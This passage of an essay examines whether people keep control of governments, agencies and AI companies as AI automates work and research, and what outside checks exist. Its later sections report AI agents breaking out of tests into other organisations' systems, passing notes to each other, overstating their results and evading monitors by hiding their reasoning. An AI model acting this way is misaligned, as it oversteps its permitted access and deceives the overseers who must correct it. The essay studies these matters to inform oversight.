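Amodei's distinction works well for a car, whose passenger chooses the destination and can complain if the car goes to the wrong place. It works less well when the people who set the task can't judge the result. In the imagined finance ministry, AI went from forecasting revenue to drafting the budget one automated task at a time, without anyone proposing that it should govern.

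The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar. In remarks Castro quotes, he imagines that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If he is right, a country could reject every formal proposal to hand decisions to AI and still end up with systems its elected leaders couldn't supervise.

Building the next AI system is the clearest case of a task that affects who governs. Amodei is largely willing to automate software development, which includes this task, but he also wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. If Claude did, capabilities could advance faster than people can control them or adapt. This exception implies that people sometimes have to limit the automation of one task to keep control of everything else.

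### Whether there is a better plan

Mowshowitz agrees that a handover is deeply unwanted and not a good solution, but he doesn't think its opponents have a better one. Apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of is either worse or so unstable that it would fall apart. He thinks most AI companies know this and speak vaguely about democracy in the hope that people and wiser AI will work something out later.

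He cites a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks that on the present course people will fail at this and quickly lose control. To succeed, they would have to cap the rate of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce a cap.

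Mowshowitz's challenge is fair to anyone who wants both superintelligence and permanent human control. It is weaker as an argument for a handover, because failing to find a good alternative doesn't make an AI ruler trustworthy. His exception is also large. In the worked example, fear of a human tyrant made an irreversible handover look attractive at 73% confidence. A country that could avoid building superintelligence would not face that tyrant, so the required confidence would return to 91%.

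Whether that option exists depends largely on the US and Chinese governments. The employee who spoke to Teslo believed that nobody could stop superintelligence any more, and many of the people who build it feel similarly helpless. Teslo has said that some want an outside force to stop them because they don't think they can stop on their own.

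## The case for human agency and what it would require

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October 2026 that he detested this sense of inevitability. He adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November with a note that the views were his own. In it, he asks how people can keep control of their institutions as AI becomes more capable. The title refers to a belief he attributes to most of the AI industry.

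### The silent consensus

OpenAI executive Dean Ball says the industry has largely accepted that AI will surpass human intelligence and then take more and more control of companies and governments, because it will be better suited to running them. He says people in the industry don't necessarily think this would be good, but accept it "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

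Some insiders do talk this way. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. Lin agreed that people should be angry, but he didn't expect to face their anger: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." Nobody has measured how common the belief is, though, and Jan Leike rejected Ball's description of it.

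Changing the minds of people who approve of a future takes an argument about values, but events can contradict the belief that it is inevitable. That belief may also be convenient for the people who promote it. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) charges that technology "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

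Ball argues that if someone who held the consensus view five or ten years ago had heard a description of today's AI, they would have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. This is good evidence that people with that view misjudged the speed of change. It is weaker evidence that people are keeping control because, as Ball himself wrote in August in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), people can be losing power while they still vote as usual. They can presumably also lose it while they keep their jobs, as a minister would by signing whatever a model recommends.

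Ball conceded to the Harvard audience that he could be wrong, and that liberalism might have to give up many of its basic principles if autonomous AI companies started outcompeting human-run ones. That is close to the future Kulveit and colleagues expect. Ball's position therefore depends on human-run organisations staying competitive, or on laws that protect them if they don't.

Ball describes his ideas for institutions in the August post. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks rulers have bargained with the public because they needed its cooperation. Without that bargain, written rights may not be enough, and he calls them "parchment barriers," a phrase borrowed from James Madison. He wants a balance of power in which no small group can dominate everyone else, but without giving every malicious person the means to harm millions. He thinks individuals should keep their autonomy in using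 AI, even if that means somewhat less security and economic growth, and that human institutions should keep directing world affairs, even if they change in ways that would seem alien today.

His most concrete proposal is that when an AI system takes a high-stakes action affecting bystanders' safety or property, someone should be able to trace that action to a responsible person or a "human-controlled organization". That would help a victim find the right defendant, but the recruiter who signs off on an AI system's rankings would also meet this requirement.

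### What other leaders have said

Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. In early November, according to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026), he wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress. He also rejected a future in which people do whatever tasks AI considers worth rewarding. That future resembles the economy Amodei sketched in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Two weeks later, Altman told *The New York Times* that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design (EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026)).

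In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal made on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, give human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it.

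Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a similar statement on 22 November, after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of AI a thousand times more capable than they are. He called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable, and opposed any "handover" of society to AI (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Meta's answer is to distribute AI widely. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg proposes that prosperity comes from empowering individuals and that safety depends on a balance of power.

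Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on what he calls "humanist superintelligence", wants AI that serves people and stays within limits. In September he told the BBC that AI needs tighter guardrails because unmanaged systems could evolve into a "silicon species" that competes with humans (Hunt, 2026, *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*).

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is the only one of these speakers who holds elected office. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

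### When "human control" is a slogan

Any of these speakers could probably endorse the others' statements, which suggests that the phrase commits them to little. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, argues that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying dangerous technology without the public's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing more advanced models after their chief executives called for a slower pace.

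Downes is a little unfair, because a limit can still bind a company even if it moves as evidence improves. Medicines regulators let a company test a drug on more people as results come in, but they judge the results themselves, and the company can't start the next trial without their permission. OpenAI's limits would have similar force if somebody outside the industry could find the safeguards inadequate and make the company wait.

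The speakers also have their own interests. Ball works at OpenAI and wants collective action on AI risks to be as narrow and modest as possible, while a shared cap would bind the rivals that might overtake the company. Meta wants billions of people to use its AI. Wang says that Zuckerberg has asked every company to spend most of its computing power on customers instead of recursive self-improvement, a rule that would probably help Meta catch up with the leaders. Microsoft sells AI to offices that want reassurance about it. Burnham gains a role for Britain in a contest between American and Chinese companies, and he has indicated that international principles should come before the domestic AI bill that a parliamentary committee asked for. These interests don't make the statements false, but they are a reason to ask what each speaker would have to give up if people took them literally.

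O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, objects that people have already lost much of the choice Altman says he is defending. He argues that software developers are free to decline to use AI but will be fired if they do, because nearly all their colleagues will outperform them. This is one developer's prediction, and he offers no figures for it, but he identifies a problem the executives' statements leave out, which is that people can have the right to refuse AI and still be unable to give up the income they would lose by refusing.

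### Unchecked power that nobody uses

Modern republican philosophers, of whom Philip Pettit is the best known, define freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is never used. Their usual example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master allows it, so he has reason to keep the master happy. An AI company can have similar power over customers who depend on it. It may treat them well for years and still be able to change its model's answers overnight.

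Democratic legitimacy is a different standard. A decision meets it if the people bound by the decision had a fair say in making it, usually through representatives, and can change it later. A company that sets rules for the public by itself fails both standards, as does a permanent AI ruler, however benevolent.

The republican and democratic views give different answers in other cases. If twenty companies sold equally good chatbots and users could move their data between them in a minute, no company could dominate its users, even though none of the users had ever voted on how a chatbot should behave. That would satisfy a republican as far as the users were concerned, but not a democrat if the chatbots also affected people who didn't use them, for example by writing most of the news.

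### Seven conditions at three levels

Power counts as checked only if someone can check it. Seven conditions help us judge whether someone can, and each takes a different form for a person using AI, an official relying on it, and a people governing itself.

| Condition | A person using AI | An official relying on it | A people governing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knows enough to question the answer | Can explain the decision to the person it affects | Can learn what is at stake before the choice |
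| A real alternative | Another tool, a human adviser or doing without | A second system, or staff who can take over | A workable policy that doesn't need the same supplier |
| Power to refuse | Can say no without losing a job or a service | Can overrule the AI without being punished for it | Can forbid a use and enforce the ban |
| Power to reverse | Can undo what an agent did | Can reopen old cases and repair the harm | Can repeal the decision at a later vote |
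| Enough time | Can think before the agent acts | Has as long as the case needs | Can debate before the change becomes permanent |
| Retained skill | Can still judge the work | Can decide a case from the file | Has public experts who can test suppliers' claims |
| Someone to hold to account | A company that must answer complaints | A superior and a tribunal | Ministers whom voters can remove |

The conditions depend on one another. Without an alternative, refusing is usually too expensive, and without skilled staff, it can be impossible to reverse a decision even when the law allows it.

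The more a decision affects people who didn't choose the AI, and the harder it is to undo, the more of these conditions it should meet. Someone could object that the conditions would make AI useless, and for individual tasks the objection is right. People take medicines they couldn't make and board aircraft they couldn't fly, and the doctor who overruled the diagnostic system in the earlier example made patients worse off. Nobody needs an appeal against a spelling correction, and a hospital could reasonably stop doctors from overruling a system that had proved better than they are. But somebody should still be able to test the system, replace it and compensate the patients it harms.

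### A person using AI

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux asks how people would know if they had started to lose their agency. One approach is to test chatbots. HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures whether an AI assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and maintains social boundaries. Language models produced and screened the simulated user requests, and a language model also scored the replies.

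The assistants gave low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between companies. Anthropic's models supported it most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an average score can hide a serious weakness. Neither more capable models nor those that followed instructions more closely were consistently better. This fits the earlier argument that obeying users is different from supporting their agency, since an assistant can do what a user asks and still leave them less able to decide the next question alone.

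Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the users were imaginary. The benchmark also covers only some of the seven conditions. Clarifying questions help with understanding, and encouraging people to learn helps them keep their skills, but a chatbot's replies cannot show whether its user could realistically leave or complain to a regulator.

Experiments with real people give more cause for worry about users' judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. The Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues studied showed a similar preference. Asking users whether they feel in control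 is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 software developers completed tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant averaged about 50%, compared with about 67% for the others. Those who had asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had let it write the code. A short experiment can't show whether the gap would last, but this one suggests that people can use the same tool either to build their skills or as a substitute for them.

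### An official relying on AI

Suppose a benefits agency's AI system decides 10,000 claims a day, and twenty reviewers spend six minutes on each claim they check. In an eight-hour day each reviewer can check 80 claims, so together they can check 1,600, or 16% of the total. The other 8,400 decisions take effect without anyone reading them.

Lack of time is the most obvious problem, and it is easy to make worse. If the agency wanted to say that a human reviews every decision, it could have the same twenty people check all 10,000 claims, but they would have just under a minute for each. Giving each claim six minutes would take 125 reviewers.

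Six minutes may also be too short for a reviewer to understand a case. In that time, they can compare a stated income with a payslip, but they probably can't discover that the system misread a long medical report. If they read a summary that the same system wrote, it may also leave out the fact the system missed.

The reviewers' *power to refuse* depends on what happens when they use it. Suppose they check a random sample of claims and overturn 4% of the decisions, or 64 a day. This is a good sign, because it shows that they can disagree with the system. It also implies that about 336 similar mistakes a day get through among the claims nobody checks. A manager who judged reviewers by how rarely they disagreed with the AI would see fewer overturned decisions and might conclude that the system had improved.

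*Reversal* takes longer than it sounds. If a faulty update goes unnoticed for ten working days, the agency will have to review 100,000 decisions again. Twenty reviewers would need about three months (62.5 working days), during which they couldn't check any new claims. A family that lost its flat in the second month wouldn't get it back when the agency paid the arrears at the end.

Suppose the agency used to employ 400 caseworkers, who each decided 25 claims a day from the file. The twenty who remain are its only real alternative to the AI, and without it they could decide 500 claims a day, or 5% of the work. They may also be losing the skill of deciding claims themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after AI began helping them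 look for growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed, but checking a machine's work evidently isn't a reliable substitute for practice.

New caseworkers may be scarce too. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy*, a paper for G20 ministers, warns that established routes into professions may erode before new ones develop. Without new junior caseworkers, the agency will eventually have nobody to promote to reviewer.

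A claimant can't sensibly hold a reviewer *accountable* if the reviewer never saw the claim or had only six minutes to review it. The head of the agency chose the system and the number of reviewers, and should answer to a minister for both. The claimant also needs a quicker remedy, such as a tribunal that can order the agency to pay.

The agency could do much better without going back to 400 caseworkers. If the AI refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, the agency could let it approve claims by itself but require a person to check every refusal, because that is where a mistake does the most harm. This would take 25 reviewers, only five more than the agency has. If the reviewers decided those claims from the file instead of checking the AI's answer, the agency would need 80 of them, and they would keep their skills. Some people whose claims were approved would still receive too little or too much,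 so the agency would need to check a sample of the approvals too.

### When the supplier changes its terms

Now suppose the agency keeps its twenty reviewers, and the supplier gives it sixty days' notice of two changes. The supplier will replace the version of the model that the agency tested, and it will stop letting the agency show claimants or tribunals the records of how the model reached a decision, because it considers them a trade secret.

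The first change would make the agency's past tests a poor guide to the new version. The second would stop reviewers from explaining refusals and leave tribunals little to examine, so both understanding and accountability would suffer. The agency has the right to reject both changes, but it has only two months, and training a caseworker takes six. For the four months until new caseworkers were ready, its staff would decide 500 claims a day while 10,000 came in. By the end, about 800,000 people would be waiting, so the agency would presumably accept the changes.

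On a republican view, the supplier had this power from the day the agency let its caseworkers go. Even in the friendly years before the notice, the agency depended on the supplier's goodwill, as a slave depends on a kind master's. The claimants were worse off still, because they depended on an agency that depended on the supplier.

The remedies have to be in place before the notice arrives. The agency could run a second supplier's model on a tenth of its claims, or keep an open-weight model ready on its own computers. It could have 80 people decide the refusals by hand, and its contract could require the supplier to keep each version available for a year. A legislature could bar public bodies from using any system whose decisions a tribunal can't examine. These measures would cost money every year and would look wasteful in most years.

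### A people governing itself

A country needs the same conditions, but a majority can't simply switch to another supplier. Voters need to understand the main choices about AI. They also need parties that offer different choices and public servants who know enough to carry out whichever one wins. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and Teslo reports that respondents did not find these visions desirable. An unpopular plan can still be legitimate, but an industry that goes ahead with one can hardly claim the public's consent.

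Having enough time may be the hardest condition to meet. Ball expects officials to build much of frontier AI governance "in a state of crisis", as more serious cyberattacks come faster. Yet in December 2025 he told Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people are supposed to have an impulse first and the government then responds. This works for changes that voters can see and later undo. But if a company can pass a point of no return in a few months, voters may react too late.

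Ball has also doubted that there is a "we" that can decide. In a 2024 passage quoted by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, he wrote that the world has no single mind and that "History does not unfold by show of hands". He is right about humanity as a whole, but a country has elections, courts and a legislature that turn many opinions into one decision that people can enforce and later repeal. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues that a citizens' assembly could do something similar across borders, where slogans would fail.

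Even a country that met all seven conditions could be trapped by its rivals. *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes systems in which every actor loses power at once, like nations in an arms race that none of them wanted. Only an agreement with the others can give each country a real alternative, which is the best argument for something like Burnham's compact.

The standards of freedom and legitimacy diverge most sharply within a country. Suppose the legislature that oversees the benefits agency abolishes appeals to save money. It debates the law openly and passes it by a large majority, and most voters, who have never claimed benefits, approve. The law has democratic legitimacy in the ordinary sense, but it leaves claimants unable to contest what the agency and its AI decide. If an unelected court then restored appeals, it would be overruling the voters to protect claimants from domination.

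Pettit tries to reconcile the two standards by arguing that citizens must be able to contest what the state does to them as well as vote on it. On that view, the legislature went too far and the court was right. But citizens can't settle how fast a country should build superintelligence, or how much work it should give to AI, by contesting decisions one at a time. No tribunal could hear a single claimant's case on these questions, because the answers affect everyone and no individual has a better right than the others to decide them.

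## Whether people still make the decisions inside AI companies

To limit how much AI research is done by AI, a country would first have to find out how much AI does now. Almost everything the public knows about this comes from the AI companies. Their most striking figures are about code, and are weaker evidence of who makes the decisions than they seem.

### Who writes the code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September the share had passed 90%, according to the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, which The Straits Times cites. These figures count only code that the company accepted, and they don't show who decided what the code should do. If an engineer asks for a tool in two sentences and Claude writes 500 lines,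 Claude has written all the code, but the engineer decided that the company needed the tool.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and simple arithmetic suggests why. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to test and studying the results, then even if the code took no time, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects. If each project needed the same amount of code as before, the amount of code would at most double too, so an eightfold rise suggests that people now use much more code per project. Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examines this kind of bottleneck in a post about the eightfold figure and notes that some colleagues disagree with the conclusions.

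Anthropic's own examples fit this explanation. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same work. The repairs were useful, but no one would have spent four years on them, so the company did not gain four years of research.

Staff give high estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) thought a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had found that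 people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

### What it means for Claude to lead

In September, Anthropic published a measurement that comes closer to showing who makes the decisions. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. As Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, AI that leads, rather than "collaborates" with people, makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. An engineer who dictates every step to Claude would raise Claude's share of the code but not this figure.

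The percentage still doesn't measure how much the work matters. If AI led 26 of a company's 100 research projects, those 26 could be minor investigations that use 2% of its computing power, or they could include the method for training its next model. The percentage would be the same in both cases, but the company would have handed over far more in the second. It also doesn't show whether a person understood the AI's choices well enough to overrule them. And Anthropic itself decides what counts as AI leading the work rather than collaborating on it.

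The writer Benjamin Todd has extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A straight line through the February and September figures would pass 50% in April 2027, so the mid-2027 date isn't far-fetched. But seven months is a short record, and Anthropic's managers could change the trend by reserving some of the work for people.

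### Who chooses what to try

Both companies say that people still choose the goals. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic says that people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

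The same pattern appears among Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool and found that people usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. But few of those customers were building frontier models, and in research the two kinds of decision are often hard to separate. For example, a researcher who wants to know why a training run keeps crashing has a clear goal, but the choice of what to check first can determine whether finding the answer takes an hour or a month.

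Anthropic tested Claude on choices like this. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for its best model in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so 51% doesn't mean the model was as good as a researcher. The improvement between models is more informative, because every model faced the same moments.

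In another experiment, Anthropic had a team of agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

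Models did much worse in a test by Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the researchers' technique did, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the technique and still didn't fully match it.

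The results are compatible, because the agents at Anthropic had to beat two people who had a week for the task, whereas Epoch's had to match a published success. Researchers try many ideas that fail before they find one worth publishing, so an ordinary researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short. Epoch has also reported on only one technique so far. Still, its finding is a good reason to doubt that a company could have let these models direct its research in the autumn of 2026.

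The models also overstated their results when they wrote them up. This matters as much for human control as the low scores do, because a manager with forty reports to read may see only the summaries. If a summary makes a failed idea look promising and the manager approves more computing power for it, the agent's exaggeration has largely determined a decision that was formally the manager's.

### When people approve more than they can check

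Anthropic expects that once people stop writing code, they will spend their time reviewing it. It also expects human review to slow AI development if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need an eight-hour workday to read eight times as much with the same care.

Anthropic has responded by having Claude check every proposed code change before the company accepts it. A retrospective test found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot website. That is valuable, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But AI increasingly writes the code and also reviews it first, and similar models may well overlook the same problems.

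Some staff already find it hard to keep up. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two remarks can't show how common this is, but the second describes someone nominally in charge of work they no longer understand.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, so a signature from somebody who doesn't understand the work doesn't count. According to the paper, automation can weaken oversight because agents produce more work to check, and people who no longer do the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. It can also strengthen oversight because agents leave extensive logs, and a company can watch them continuously in a way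 that human employees would never accept. Automation could also free researchers to do more checking, as long as their managers don't use the time to speed up development.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Its main conclusion, as Mowshowitz reports it, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks research done by AI probably accounts for most of the increase. At twice the pace, a company's reviewers have half as long to judge each step.

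### What outsiders can see

A company doesn't have to announce that it has let AI take over a decision. Apollo Research, which published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, has also studied this "handoff" inside AI companies. Its central concern is that outsiders can't see which decisions the companies have automated. A company could truthfully say that people approve every training run even if, over the previous year, those people had stopped changing anything the AI proposed.

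*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies set written rules on who may use a system internally and for what, and that they give selected outsiders, including governments, information too sensitive to publish. With the second proposal, companies would not have to choose between revealing trade secrets publicly and revealing nothing, but voters would still have to trust whoever received the information.

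According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence for them, but readers can't check most of the reasons behind those conclusions. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

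Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic wrote that threshold and holds most of the evidence about whether the company has crossed it.

### What the 2026 incidents revealed about the companies

In 2026, AI agents exceeded the limits of internal tests and reached other organisations' systems. These incidents are evidence of how quickly the people in charge notice and understand a problem. At OpenAI, two months passed between the first signs in May and the audit in July.

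*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off for the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the company's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Testing a model without safeguards can be reasonable, since safeguards may hide what it can do. But such a test needs more human attention than an ordinary one, and this one evidently didn't get enough.

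Anthropic discovered that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of past tests and found three such cases, later four, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It had run those tests without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions of Claude. It already had the records, but nobody had searched them for this problem. Any company with thousands of agents will accumulate more records than its staff can read, so keeping complete logs doesn't ensure that anyone knows what happened.

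OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Over the next five weeks, the public learned that the agents had breached a second company and had passed notes to each other for months, and a technical report showed that the monitoring had failed. Some of the delay may have been unavoidable, because OpenAI was still investigating. Alan Chan, who was lead author on *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable". Even so, a regulator that relied on the first announcement would have lacked important facts for weeks.

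In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. That counts in its favour, because somebody there stopped expensive work even though competitors were presumably carrying on. The incidents suggest that people at OpenAI still had the authority to stop their systems, but were less able to find out in time that they needed to.

### Models that are harder to supervise

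Finding out in time may become harder. Many current models write out some of their reasoning before they act, and supervisors can read it to see what a model is trying to do. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where models were told to escape a weak simulated enclosure, recent models more often than earlier ones evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute thinks other monitoring methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

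The models in those tests were following instructions, so the finding concerns their abilities rather than their goals. It matters even if they never misbehave, because a research manager has to know why an agent preferred one experiment to another to disagree with its reasons. Otherwise, the manager can only accept the choice or repeat the work. Evaluators have a related problem, because their tests are becoming too easy for the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

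Mills's November report in Axios described many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The sources were unnamed, but a few people have spoken openly. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, stayed but said the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

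Employees who are free to say this in public are presumably free to say it at work, which is some evidence of healthy internal debate but doesn't show that their objections change decisions. If managers go ahead with a training run over staff objections, people have still made the decision, though it is less clear what the managers have decided if they go ahead because they believe nobody can stop.

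### What people decide and what they only approve

In late 2026, people at the leading companies still make the largest decisions, such as whether to train, pause or release a model. They also choose most research goals, though Claude's share of those choices at Anthropic has grown quickly. AI makes most decisions about how to carry out the work. People approve many other decisions without having time to examine them properly, and this group has probably grown the most.

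| Decision | Who makes it in late 2026 | What would show a change |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train, pause or release a model | People, according to the companies | Managers stop altering or rejecting what AI recommends |
| Which problems to work on | Mostly people | AI-led projects receive a large share of computing power |
| Which experiment to run next | People and AI, with AI's role growing | Researchers rarely redirect an agent |
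| How to write the code | Mostly AI | This has already changed |
| Whether the work is sound | People approve, and AI does part of the checking | Reviews get shorter while later audits find more mistakes |

Chan and colleagues propose measurements that would help fill in the last column. Companies could record how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and what each AI system has permission to do. With more effort, they could also recheck finished work to count the mistakes that human reviewers missed. Governments could collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and publish totals for the whole industry. The measurements OpenAI published in November already include how researchers spend their time.

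No single measurement would be enough to tell whether people still make the decisions. Anthropic reports, for example, that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. Claude may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking its work closely. Suppose staff correct 20% of Claude's work one year and 5% the next. If audits find serious mistakes in 2% of the finished work in both years, Claude has probably improved. If that share rises from 2% to 10%, staff are approving work they would once have corrected.

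Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long it takes to build a system alongside how long it takes to check it. If building takes six months and checking takes two, the checkers can finish well before the next model is ready. If building falls to one month and checking still takes two, the next model will be ready before anyone has finished checking the last one. The company would then have to let the finished model wait or let people approve it without knowing whether it was safe.

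## Who outside a company can check or stop it

If a company finishes a new model before anyone has finished checking the last one, it has strong commercial reasons not to wait. Since September 2026, companies and governments have announced many ways for outsiders to look at what the companies are doing, but very few let an outsider make a company wait.

| Arrangement | Status | What the outsider sees | At what stage | Can it stop anything? | Penalty | Who can remove it |
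|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's staff at Anthropic | Voluntary | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | During development | No | Bad publicity | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Voluntary | What OpenAI approves | During training and internal use | No | Bad publicity | OpenAI |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary | What each company and its auditor agree | From the end of 2026 | No | None in law | The companies or the president |
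| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety plans, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | At release, after incidents and at intervals | No | Up to $1 million per violation | State legislators, or Congress by overriding them |
| EU AI Act | In force | Documents and the model itself | Once a model is on sale, with earlier stages in dispute | Yes, sales in the EU | Up to 3% of global turnover | EU legislators |
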